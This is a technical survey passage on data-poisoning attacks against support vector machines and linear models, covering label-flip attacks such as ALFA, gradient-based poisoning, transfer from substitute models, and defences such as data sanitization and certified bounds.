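The 2011 heuristic gives the attacker a list of plausible flips without defining the best ones. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert supplied the definition. With B for the attacker's budget, and C for the SVM's constant as before, their problem is

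max over z of Σ V(y, f_z(x)), summed over all (x, y) in T

subject to

f_z = argmin over f of [ C Σᵢ V(y′ᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + ‖f‖² ], where y′ᵢ = yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ)

Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B, and each zᵢ is 0 or 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- zᵢ is 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, so y′ᵢ is either −yᵢ or yᵢ.
- V is the loss function, which for an SVM is the hinge loss.
- T is a test set with correct labels.
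- f_z is the classifier that the victim gets by training on the flipped labels, and ‖f‖² is the regulariser.
- cᵢ is what it costs the attacker to flip label i, in effort or in risk of discovery. If every cost is 1, B is simply the number of flips.

The first line is the outer problem and the second is the inner one. They conflict because the victim wants a classifier with a low loss that generalises well, and the attacker wants a high loss on the test set. The attacker can influence the classifier only by choosing z, and training then produces the classifier that suits those labels best. Each flip can move the boundary and change how much harm the other flips do, so picking flips one at a time according to the current classifier is unreliable.

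### A data set small enough to search

Six points on a line are enough to show this. The points at −4, −3, −2 and −1 are labelled negative, and those at 4 and 6 are labelled positive. The victim fits f(x) = wx + b with the squared loss (y − f(x))² and no regulariser, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Because the six positions add up to zero, the solution is w = Σxᵢyᵢ/82 and b = Σyᵢ/6. With the correct labels, the boundary is at 1.37 and all six points are classified correctly.

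An attacker with two flips has 22 options: no flip, six single flips and 15 pairs. He can retrain for each of them and count the mistakes against the true labels. These are the most informative cases:

| Flipped points | Boundary after retraining | Mistakes out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.83 | 2 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 and 6 | None, all points classified as negative | 2 |
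| 4 and 6 | None, all points classified as negative | 2 |
| −4 and −3 | −4.56 | 4 |

The best single flip for the attacker is that of the point at 6, which causes two mistakes, but adding any second flip to it causes no more. The best pair to flip is −4 and −3, though neither flip does any harm alone. An attacker who flips the two points furthest from the original boundary would choose −4 and 6 and cause only two mistakes.

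The example also shows that the outer problem as written maximizes the loss, which is not quite the same as maximizing the number of mistakes. If T consists of the six points with their true labels, flipping 4 and 6 gives a total squared loss of 8.0, and flipping −4 and −3 gives 5.5. An attacker who solved the bilevel problem exactly would therefore flip 4 and 6 and cause only half the maximum number of mistakes. The hinge loss has the same weakness in principle.

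Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 flips among 100 points, and trying them all at a thousand retrainings per second would take about 550 years. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 points, a search over more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. A better exact method is unlikely to help much in general. Even the simplest bilevel problems, with linear objectives and constraints, are strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them in a reasonable time.

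### How ALFA finds its flips

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert therefore replaced the bilevel problem with an easier one. They called the resulting algorithm ALFA, for adversarial label flips attack. It begins by training a classifier f_S on the clean data. It then looks for flipped labels y′ and a new classifier f that together minimise

C Σᵢ [V(y′ᵢ, f(xᵢ)) − V(y′ᵢ, f_S(xᵢ))] + ‖f‖²

This expression is low when the new classifier fits the new labels well and the original classifier fits them badly. A classifier that fits such labels should do poorly on the original labels, and so on the test set. The two levels no longer conflict, because training also minimises the terms that contain f. The expression also no longer includes the test set.

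The problem still contains a yes-or-no decision for every point. ALFA lists each point twice, once with its original label and once with the opposite one, and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1. It allows fractional weights, then alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, it trains an SVM on the weighted copies. This is a quadratic program, like ordinary SVM training.
2. With the SVM fixed, it recomputes the weights by linear programming, subject to the attacker's budget.

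When every flip costs the same, the second step amounts to sorting. Let ξ be a copy's hinge loss under the original classifier and ε its loss under the current one. The gain from flipping a point is

(ε − ξ for the original label) − (ε − ξ for the flipped label)

and the best choice is to flip the points with the largest positive gains, up to the budget. ALFA starts with every ε at zero, so its first choice is the points that the original classifier gets right by the widest margin.

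Later rounds can change that choice. Suppose the original classifier puts points P and Q on the correct side, with scores of 1.5 and 2. In the first round P's gain is 2.5 and Q's is 3, so Q comes first. Suppose that after retraining P is on the wrong side with a score of 0.5, while Q is still on the correct side with a score of 1.8. P's gain is now (1.5 − 0) − (0.5 − 2.5) = 3.5, and Q's is (0 − 0) − (2.8 − 3) = 0.2. ALFA therefore keeps P's flip, which the new classifier has adapted to, and may drop Q's, which has had little effect.

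Neither step makes the objective worse. In practice, the alternation settled after 5 to 10 rounds, and ALFA then flipped the labels with the largest weights that fitted the budget. For a training set of 300 points, this took about three seconds.

The alternation is fast, but it stops when neither step alone can improve the result, so it may miss a better combination. The simplified objective also differs from the original one. With the squared loss and no regulariser, as in the six-point example, it ranks all sets of flips in the same order as the loss on the correctly labelled training points does. This is not true in general for the hinge loss. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe ALFA's flips as "near-optimal", but they do not prove how close to the optimum the flips are, and their exhaustive search never finished.

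### What the flips did to SVMs

The experiments compared ALFA with three simpler strategies: flipping labels at random, flipping the points nearest to the boundary first, and flipping the furthest first. Each ran against SVMs with a linear kernel and with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures similarity by distance and allows curved boundaries. The first tests used two artificial patterns in the plane, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a parabola. The attacker flipped 20 of 100 training labels, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured these error rates on 800 test points:

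| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabola, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

ALFA did the most damage in all four cases. The paper concludes that random flips hardly change the error. This is true of the straight pattern, but on the parabola they nearly doubled the RBF error.

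The second set of tests used ten public data sets with two balanced classes, so that guessing gives an error of 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured what share of the training labels an attacker had to flip to bring the SVM to that level, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. With 200 training points, the averages over the ten data sets work out as follows:

| Kernel | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
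|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| RBF | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

With the linear kernel, ALFA's optimization barely improved on flipping the furthest points first. According to the paper, ALFA needed fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels, but the paper's results contradict this for the linear kernel. Across ten data sets and three training-set sizes, furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA in 12 of the 30 comparisons and the same number in two. With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips in all 30.

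The low figures for the RBF kernel need caution. On half of the data sets, ALFA reduced the SVM to guessing by flipping no more than 10% of the 200 labels. But on covtype, a data set about forest cover, random flips did the same with only 6.6%, and with only 2.5% when there were 100 training points. A classifier that random errors can ruin so easily was probably not much better than guessing before the flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used the same value of the SVM's constant throughout and do not mention tuning it. The required share of flips also rose with the amount of data. On a9a, drawn from census records, it went from 7.7% with 100 points to 14.1% with 300. Experiments on such small training sets may therefore understate the share of labels a real attack would need to flip.

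On some data sets, flipping the furthest points first pushed the RBF error above 50%, while ALFA kept it at 50%. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert count this in ALFA's favour, because a victim can make a classifier that is wrong more than half the time useful again by reversing its answers. This is reasonable if the victim notices. But the outer problem is to maximize the loss on the test set, and by that measure an error of 60% is normally better for the attacker than one of 50%.

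They also tried ALFA on an SVM with the kernel correction of 2011. The corrected SVM withstood random flips but still performed badly under ALFA, as one would expect, since the correction assumes independent errors. The paper gives no figures for this test.

### Several heuristics for the same optimum

By 2015 the two lines of work had merged in a paper by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, who included Nelson, Biggio's co-author on the 2011 paper, and all three researchers behind ALFA. They restated the problem with the loss on the correctly labelled training data as the attacker's objective, and compared four ways of approximating the best flips.

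A second attack, after ALFA, is ALFA-CR, which treats labels as continuous numbers so that a label can be partly flipped. It computes how the SVM would respond to a small change in each label and moves the labels in the direction that raises the attacker's objective. At regular intervals it fully flips the labels that have moved furthest, increasing the number of flips by one each time until it reaches the flip budget. This use of gradient ascent comes from *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which changes a point's features instead of its label.

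ALFA-Tilt is a revision of the 2011 heuristic. It generates candidate sets of flips in the same way but keeps the set that turns the hyperplane through the largest angle, instead of the one with the highest test error. The formula in the paper is presumably a misprint, because it maximises the cosine of this angle, which would select the smallest turn. The angle predicts the test error well if the data are spread evenly through the feature space, but real data rarely are.

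The fourth method, correlated clusters, starts each cluster from a randomly chosen single flip. It tries adding or reversing random flips, retrains the SVM each time, and counts its mistakes against the correct labels, whereas ALFA and ALFA-CR rely on the hinge loss. It keeps the changes that do the most harm and periodically discards the least harmful clusters. In the six-point example, a cluster that started with −4 would find the best pair at its next step if it tried −3, even though −4 alone causes no mistakes. The method takes much longer to run than ALFA or ALFA-CR.

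The comparison used the straight and parabolic patterns again, this time with 20 flips among 200 training points, or 10%. The error rates on 800 test points were:

| Strategy | Straight, linear | Straight, RBF | Parabola, linear | Parabola, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Best of ten random sets | 5.5% | 5.5% | 25.8% | 5.9% |
| Nearest first | 4.1% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
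| Furthest first | 4.9% | 2.4% | 26.8% | 2.9% |
| ALFA | 4.9% | 10.4% | 27.5% | 14.6% |
| ALFA-CR | 8.0% | 14.5% | 26.9% | 13.1% |
| ALFA-Tilt | 5.1% | 16.4% | 25.0% | 8.6% |
| Correlated clusters | 10.0% | 11.9% | 27.5% | 21.8% |

No method is best in all four columns, and ALFA falls well short of the best result in three of them. The flips it found in 2012 were therefore probably further from optimal than their description suggested. The best results here may also fall short of the optimum, which remains unknown. None of the attacks achieves much with the linear kernel on the parabola, because a straight boundary already misclassifies a quarter of the points.

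Xiao, Biggio and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five real data sets, with 500 training points each and the SVM tuned by cross-validation. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four attacks brought the error close to 50%, while the simple strategies barely reached 30%. Furthest-first again did rather well against linear SVMs and poorly against the RBF kernel. Correlated clusters came close to 50% on dna and seismic with the RBF kernel, and ALFA and ALFA-Tilt did about as well on two other data sets in far less time. In these tests the chosen flips clearly did more damage than random ones, but attacking a tuned SVM with more data took roughly twice the share of flips that had been enough on half of the data sets in 2012.

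On the straight pattern, all four attacks did more damage with the RBF kernel than with the linear kernel. Earlier theory had suggested that RBF kernels might offer some protection, because their bounded values limit how far a single point with extreme features can move the solution. But a label flip doesn't need extreme features, and a curved boundary is easier to bend around a group of flipped points than a straight one.

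All these results assume an attacker who knows the learner and the entire training set, and for whom every flip is equally difficult and risky. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose this case deliberately to measure the worst damage, and left attackers with partial knowledge to later work. Treating all flips alike is also unrealistic, because in a shared spam filter, a user who reports an obvious advertisement as legitimate is more likely to be discovered than one who mislabels a borderline newsletter. The 2012 formulation allows for such differences through the costs cᵢ, but its experiments set them all to 1. The points that ALFA tries first, and those that the 2011 heuristic prefers, would become the riskiest to flip if a defender checked the most obvious cases.

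### Later defences

The kernel correction was meant to make an SVM depend on more of its training points. *Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* (2017), which Fabio Roli co-wrote, does this more directly by changing the regulariser to one based on the infinity norm, the largest absolute value in a vector. Penalising only the largest value tends to make the SVM use more support vectors and weight them more equally, so a mislabelled one has less influence. The paper reports a significant improvement under malicious label flips in a malware-detection task.

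Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had suggested another approach, which they did not test: treating training as a game in which the attacker looks for the most harmful flips and the learner, knowing which labels might be false, retrains to limit the damage. The learner would then prepare for coordinated flips instead of independent errors. But each round requires solving the attacker's problem, for which only heuristics exist, and a learner that withstands ALFA's flips may still be vulnerable to flips chosen by another method.

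Data sanitization does not require solving the attacker's problem. Paudice and colleagues proposed correcting suspicious labels before training. Their method changes a training point's label if a large enough majority of its nearest neighbours have the other label. This works against isolated flips deep inside a class, the kind that furthest-first produces. It is less suited to flips that lie close together, because the flipped points then have neighbours with the same wrong label. It can also change correct labels where the two classes overlap.

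## Computing the most damaging training point for a support vector machine

An attacker who flips labels has a finite number of options, but one who adds a training point can also choose its features, which vary continuously, so he cannot try every possibility. He can instead use calculus to work out how moving the point slightly would change the trained model, then move it in the direction that does more harm. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov used this method to attack SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). Their attacker adds one mislabelled point to the training data and changes its features step by step, retraining the SVM as he goes.

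### The attacker's problem

Let x_c be the features of the added point and y_c its label. The attacker fixes the label and looks for the most harmful features. To measure harm, he uses a validation set, which consists of correctly labelled examples that are not in the training set. His problem is

max over x_c of L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ)), summed over the validation set

where f is the SVM that the victim gets by training on the clean data plus the added point. L is the hinge loss on the validation set. The added point does not appear in the sum and affects L only through f.

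Gradient ascent requires the slope of L with respect to every feature. The attacker could estimate these slopes by shifting one feature at a time and retraining, but for a small image of 784 pixels that would take 784 retrainings per step. Implicit differentiation gives all the slopes from a single trained model.

### Predicting the result of retraining

One-parameter regression shows how this works. Suppose the victim fits f(x) = wx by least squares to four points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, each with y = x. The slope w is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ² = 10/10 = 1. If the attacker adds a point (x, y), retraining gives

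w = (10 + xy)/(10 + x²)

If the attacker adds a point with label y = −1 and x between −3 and 3, the most damaging choice is x = 3, which lowers the slope to 7/19, or about 0.37.

Here the attacker could simply differentiate the formula. Most learners have no such formula, but a trained model still satisfies an optimality condition: at the minimum, the derivative of the training loss with respect to w is zero. In the example, this means

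w(10 + x²) − (10 + xy) = 0

The condition holds before the attacker moves the point, and it holds again after the move and the retraining. The left side therefore stays at zero as x changes, so its derivative with respect to x is zero too:

(10 + x²)·dw/dx + 2xw − y = 0

dw/dx = (y − 2xw)/(10 + x²)

At x = 3, this is (−1 − 2.21)/19, or −0.17. If the attacker moves the point to 3.1, the predicted slope is 0.3515, and retraining gives 0.3519.

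For a model with many parameters θ and a smooth training loss, the same argument gives

dθ/dx = −H⁻¹B

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. B measures how the first derivatives change when the attacker moves the point. Both depend only on the current data and model.

### The optimality conditions of an SVM

An SVM needs a slightly different treatment because the hinge loss has a kink. Let gᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1, which is negative when point i falls short of the margin. In a trained SVM, every training point belongs to one of three groups:

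- reserve points, with gᵢ > 0 and αᵢ = 0;
- margin support vectors, with gᵢ = 0 and αᵢ between 0 and C;
- error support vectors, with gᵢ < 0 and αᵢ = C.

In addition, Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, which follows from the choice of b.

Suppose the attacker moves his point so little that no point changes group. The coefficients of the reserve points then remain at 0 and those of the error support vectors at C. Only b and the coefficients of the margin support vectors can change, and they have to change in such a way that gᵢ stays at zero for every margin support vector. With Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where K is the kernel, this means

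Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ dαⱼ + yᵢ db + α_c dQᵢ_c = 0, for every margin support vector i

Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0

Both sums run over the margin support vectors. If there are s of them, these are s + 1 linear equations with s + 1 unknowns, which the attacker solves by inverting a matrix. He can then compute the effect on any validation point k:

dgₖ = α_c dQₖ_c + Σⱼ Qₖⱼ dαⱼ + yₖ db

The first term is the direct influence of the added point, and the other two are the response of the rest of the model. Summing −dgₖ over the validation points with positive loss gives the gradient of L.

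These equations are exact while the added point is an error support vector, as a mislabelled point deep inside the other class normally is. If it becomes a margin support vector, moving it also changes its own optimality condition, an effect the paper's formula omits. The printed formulas are also worth checking before implementation. The conference version of *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* omits a factor in the matrix inverse, which a later version restores. Both versions omit a minus sign from the final gradient, so the gradient as printed points in the direction that decreases the attacker's objective.

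The features of the added point enter only through the kernel, so the method also works for curved boundaries. The attacker moves the input itself, whereas Kloft and Laskov had computed their attack points in the detector's feature space and then had to find real web requests to match. With a linear kernel, the derivative of K(xᵢ, x_c) is xᵢ, however far away the added point is, but with the RBF kernel it shrinks rapidly with distance. In the paper's first experiment, two points have a kernel value of 0.78 at distance 1 and only 0.002 at distance 5, so an added point far from the data has almost no effect.

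The complete attack has five steps:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a training point of one class and give the copy the opposite label.
3. Update the SVM to include the copy. An existing method for incremental training adjusts the old solution, which is faster than starting again.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation set and move the copy a small, fixed distance in that direction.
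5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the validation loss hardly rises any more.

### Where the method breaks

The prediction fails as soon as a training point moves from one group to another. In a small example, a linear SVM with C = 1 has positive training points at (1, 0) and (0, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). The attacker copies the point at (0, 0), labels the copy as negative and moves it up to (0, q). As long as q is below 1, training gives w = (1, −q) and b = 0, so the boundary starts vertical and tilts as q increases. A positive validation point at (0.5, 1) has a score of 0.5 − q, so the SVM misclassifies it once q is above 0.5.

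The copy's score is −q². At q = 1 it reaches −1, so the SVM fits the false label with a full margin and the copy becomes a margin support vector. For q ≥ 1, training gives w = (1, −1/q), and raising the copy further tilts the boundary back. An attacker who computed the gradient at q = 0.5 and jumped to q = 2 would expect the validation point to score −1.5, but after retraining it scores 0.

The attacker cannot easily calculate how far he can go before a point changes group. He could try several step lengths and keep the best, but each trial would require another update of the SVM, and updates for large steps take a lot of computation. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov therefore took many tiny steps of equal length. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which restates the attack, still uses a fixed step for the same reason. Because the attacker updates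 the SVM after every step, a change of group can spoil only the step in which it happens.

If the added point becomes a reserve point, the attack stops, because every term of the gradient contains α_c, which is then zero. To avoid this, the attacker has to start from a point well inside the class he copied it from, where the false label fits badly. Because α_c cannot exceed C, a smaller C also limits the harm a single point can do, as Barreno and colleagues had hoped stronger regularisation would.

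Gradient ascent can also end at a local maximum. In the regression example with y = −1, let the attacker measure the squared loss on the four clean points. The outcome then depends on where he starts:

| Starting position | Final position | Slope after retraining | Loss on the clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.37 | 3.99 |
| −0.7 | −0.49 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

An attacker who starts from −0.7 ends up with a point that does practically no harm. Starting from several points and keeping the best result reduces the risk of this, but takes several times as much computation.

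The amount of computation is already considerable. A run on images of digits took several hundred steps, each of which required updating the SVM and solving a system of equations. According to Biggio and Roli, gradient-based poisoning takes much more computation than gradient-based evasion because the model must be retrained repeatedly, while in evasion it stays fixed. They consider this way of computing the gradient impractical for neural networks and prefer to differentiate through the steps of training.

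### Experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits

The first experiment used two overlapping clouds of points in the plane, with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. The attacker added a single point, about 2% of the resulting training set. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also retrained the SVM with the added point at every position in a square around the data, so they could compare the attack's final position with a full map of the loss.

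With the RBF kernel, the attack ended at a local maximum of the loss, which also had the highest classification error in the square. With the linear kernel, it reached a corner of the region the researchers had allowed. They had set this limit because they considered the error surface unbounded. The loss is actually bounded, because training keeps the norm of w below √(2Cn) for n training points, but it can keep rising as the point moves outwards.

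The maps of the hinge loss and the classification error look alike, which supports using the loss as a substitute for the error, although the six-point example of label flips shows that the two can disagree. The damage was modest, since the colour scales of the error maps end at about 6% for the linear kernel and 3.5% for the RBF kernel.

The attack did much more harm in the second experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and linear SVMs that distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each SVM trained on 100 images, and the attacker had 500 more for validation. In the runs shown in the paper, one added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the mislabelled copy in its original position, so the whole increase comes from moving it.

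One poisoned image in 101 is only about 1% of the training set, yet the damage far exceeds the error that Kearns and Li proved unavoidable at that share. With 784 features, 100 images probably leave the boundary free to turn in many directions, whereas 50 points in the plane constrain it fairly well.

The altered images remain partly recognisable. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled as 1 becomes straighter, the lower part of a 9 labelled as 8 becomes rounder, and a 4 labelled as 0 acquires a ring of noise. The validation error was generally higher than the test error, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attribute to the smaller validation sample. A higher validation error would be expected, since the attacker optimizes the image for those 500 validation examples.

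They then added more points, up to about 8% of the training data, and averaged the results over repeated runs with different samples. The error rose steadily with the share of poisoned data for all three pairs of digits, but it varied greatly between runs. The attacker optimized the points one after another. Optimizing them together or choosing better starting points might do more damage, but the researchers left both to future work.

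These results describe a worst case, in which the attacker knows the learner and the whole training set. The paper calls this assumption generally unrealistic and suggests that the attacker could use similar data of his own instead, but it does not test this. All the experiments used an SVM with C = 1 and no defence.

The attacker also has to control the label of his point. This would be difficult against a spam filter whose users label the mail. The dictionary attack has an advantage there because it works with correct labels. Finally, the attacker has to produce a real object with the features he computed. This is easy for images, because the features are the pixels, but a small change in a word count may not correspond to any possible e-mail.

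### Which paper was first

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* appeared in June 2012. Xiao and colleagues presented their label-flip attack about two months later, at a conference in Montpellier that began on 27 August. Neither paper cites the other, so the two groups probably reached the problem independently.

In their June 2012 paper, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solve a bilevel problem without calling it one. They describe the task as optimizing a performance measure on the condition that the SVM remains optimal for its training data, and then work directly with the optimality conditions. In their label-flip paper of the same year, Xiao and colleagues state both levels explicitly and use the term "bilevel". Biggio, Nelson and Laskov therefore deserve credit for the first published approximate solution for indiscriminate poisoning, and Xiao and colleagues for the first explicit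 bilevel formulation.

Later histories assign the credit differently. Cinà and colleagues call the June paper the pioneering work on bilevel poisoning. They put label flips in a separate category and describe the label-flip problem as NP-hard, without mentioning that it is also bilevel. Biggio and Roli likewise count the June paper among those that formalized poisoning as a bilevel problem. The paper's mathematics does have that form, though the paper doesn't describe it that way.

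The June paper also overstates its novelty. It presents itself as the first step towards analysing how SVMs withstand attacks on their training data, but the same three researchers had attacked SVMs with label flips in 2011, and it does not cite that work. It cites Nelson's attack on SpamBayes for a different point but omits it from the earlier work on poisoning.

### From security conferences to machine learning

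The early attacks came from people who worked on computer security. Roberto Perdisci, the first author of the fake-flow attack on Polygraph, was affiliated with both Georgia Tech and the University of Cagliari in Sardinia, Italy. Biggio and Roli later worked on poisoning at Cagliari. Nelson took part in the Berkeley work on the sphere, the spam filter and the backbone detector before he moved to Tübingen in Germany, where Laskov worked.

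According to the University of Liechtenstein, the three future authors were together in Tübingen in 2011 and wondered whether attacks that worked on very simple learners would also work on the more complex ones in general use. The paper lists Biggio's affiliation as Cagliari, so he was presumably a visitor.

Poisoning research also moved from security and networking venues toward machine-learning ones. The attacks on Polygraph appeared at security conferences, the dictionary attack at a workshop on internet threats, and the attack on the backbone detector at a conference on internet measurement. In 2007, a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, brought security and machine learning together, and Kloft and Laskov published their 2010 analysis at a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The June 2012 paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine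 Learning (ICML), where the audience knew SVMs as a standard method and had less reason to think about attackers.

Ten years later, the paper received ICML's Test of Time Award for lasting influence (ICML, *Test of Time Award*, 2022). The committee considered it one of the earliest and most influential papers on poisoning (AIhub, *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced*, 2022). By then, Biggio was at Cagliari, Laskov was at the University of Liechtenstein, and Nelson was at Robust Intelligence, a company in San Francisco (Liechtenstein Marketing, *Test of Time Award goes to University of Liechtenstein researcher*, 2022).

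## A few heavily altered points against linear models

The attacker in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) added one image to a training set of a hundred and could change its pixels almost at will. Later work on linear models mostly kept to this few-points setting, in which the attacker controls a small share of the training data, can alter those points heavily, and cannot change the rest. Researchers first extended the method to other learners and to attackers who know less. From 2017 they also tested it against learners that filter their data before training, and the results depended heavily on the data set.

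### Who can add a few points

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) argue that adding data is much easier than changing it. Many systems constantly take in product reviews, user feedback or insurance claims, so an attacker may need only a user account to add data. To alter existing records, the attacker would first have to break into the system.

The label is often the harder part, because most of the attacks below need points whose label does not fit their features. A reviewer who supplies both a text and a star rating controls both. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) point out in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* that a user of a shared spam filter can alter the mail in his own inbox and then label it. Malware collectors are harder to deceive. They catch samples with honeypots, machines that deliberately expose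 known flaws, and may label the samples with antivirus software. An attacker can send a honeypot any file, but he has to build it so that the antivirus software gives it the label he wants.

### From support vector machines to feature selection

The 2012 method needs only an optimality condition, so it also works for other learners that have one. Xiao and colleagues applied it to LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. All three fit a linear function f(x) = w·x + b by minimising

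(1/n) Σᵢ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w)

and differ only in the penalty Ω. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights. LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so discards those features. The elastic net mixes the two.

LASSO's penalty has a kink at zero, where its slope can be anything from −1 to 1. At the minimum, however, this slope must exactly balance the slope of the loss, which the attacker can compute, so the attacker can work out which value applies. The paper's equations then hold the penalty's slope fixed while the poisoned point moves. This is correct for non-zero weights, but a zero weight normally stays at zero after a small move, and the equations as printed let it change.

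The experiments used a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 features, each counting how often a keyword occurs in the file. Xiao and colleagues capped the counts at 20, because otherwise an attacker could stuff a file with keywords and influence training without limit. Each detector trained on 300 files. When the attacker added 75 poisoned files, or 20% of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels did much less harm.

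Poisoning disrupted LASSO's feature selection sooner than it raised the error rate. With less than 5% of the files poisoned, the 30 features that LASSO ranked highest overlapped with its original choice hardly more than a random selection would. Two random selections of 30 features out of 114 have about eight in common. The paper concludes that the attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily. The measurement supports only the weaker claim that the new selection has little to do with the old one, and doesn't show that an attacker can decide which features LASSO selects.

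LASSO was the most vulnerable of the three, probably because it relies on few features. Ridge regression spreads its weights more evenly, which limits the influence of a single training point.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the test that the 2012 paper had only suggested. Their attacker did not see the victim's training data and computed the poisoning points on 300 other files from the same collection. These points did practically the same damage as points computed on the victim's own data.

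### Attacks computed on a substitute model

That attacker still knew which learner the victim used. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues dropped this assumption too. Their attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, computes poisoned points against it, and adds them to the victim's training set. If the points also harm the victim's model, the attack transfers.

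A short calculation indicates when this should work. Let g be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to the features of a poisoned point, and ĝ the same gradient for the substitute. If the attacker moves the point a small distance d along ĝ, the victim's loss rises by about

d · (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = d‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knows the victim's model would move along g itself and gain d‖g‖. The length of g therefore measures how vulnerable the victim is, and the cosine measures what share of the possible damage the substitute achieves. With g = (3, 4) and ĝ = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the attacker loses almost nothing. With ĝ = (5, 0), it is 0.6.

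The third quantity Demontis and colleagues considered is how much the substitute's loss changes when the substitute is trained on a different sample. If the loss changes a lot, a point that harms one model may not harm another.

The calculation holds when poisoned points move only a little, but they often move far, so it needs testing by experiment. In the main experiment, the victims trained on 500 images of the digits 8 and 9 plus up to 125 poisoned images. Gradient alignment predicted how much of the damage transferred. The best substitutes were mostly regularised about as much as the victim, although strongly regularised logistic and ridge models were good substitutes for linear victims in general. The variability of the loss mattered little, and among SVM substitutes, attacks built on those with more variable losses even transferred better.

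Some attacks transferred from a substitute model did more damage than attacks computed on the victim's own model. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the substitute's smoother loss, on which gradient ascent is less likely to stop at a poor local maximum. The full-knowledge attacks were therefore weaker than the worst case they were supposed to show.

The same experiments supported Barreno and colleagues' 2006 advice to use stronger regularisation. When the attacker knew the model, the attack did more damage to the weakly regularised version of each learner than to the strongly regularised one. The difference was statistically significant for all four learners on the digits and for three of the four on a smaller set of face photographs. However, these learners trained on whatever data they received.

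### A bound on what can pass a filter

Data sanitization usually means removing the training points that look least like the others. RONI, the test proposed for SpamBayes in 2008, instead judged a message by its effect on a retrained filter. Steinhardt and colleagues studied two geometric rules that need no retraining. For a point x with label y, let μ be the mean of class y and ν the mean of the other class. The sphere rule keeps the point if it is close enough to its own mean:

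‖x − μ‖ ≤ r

The slab rule considers only the direction from one mean to the other:

|(x − μ)·(μ − ν)| ≤ s

The defender sets r and s so that the rules discard a chosen share of the data.

New attacks can always defeat a filter that withstood the old ones, so Steinhardt and colleagues looked for a limit on all attacks at once. Suppose the victim trains on n clean points and εn poisoned points that passed the filter. Training picks the model with the lowest loss on this mixture, so no other model θ has a lower one. Since the loss is never negative, it follows that for every θ

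victim's average loss on the clean data ≤ L(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

where L(θ) is the average loss of θ on the clean data, and the maximum runs over all points that the filter would let through.

To obtain a guarantee, the defender therefore needs to find only one model that fits the clean data well and does not fit the worst permitted point too badly. If its loss is 0.02 on the clean data and 2 on the worst permitted point, then 3% of poison cannot raise the victim's loss above 0.08. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error cannot exceed 8%. If the filter also lets through points with a loss of 10, this limit rises to 32%.

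An algorithm finds a good θ by repeatedly finding the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusting the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that point. The points it finds also make up an attack. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, the loss this attack causes on the combined training data approaches the bound as the number of points grows.

The guarantee assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter to the model. The defender also needs clean data to compute the bound, so the bound can help in choosing a filter in advance but cannot certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

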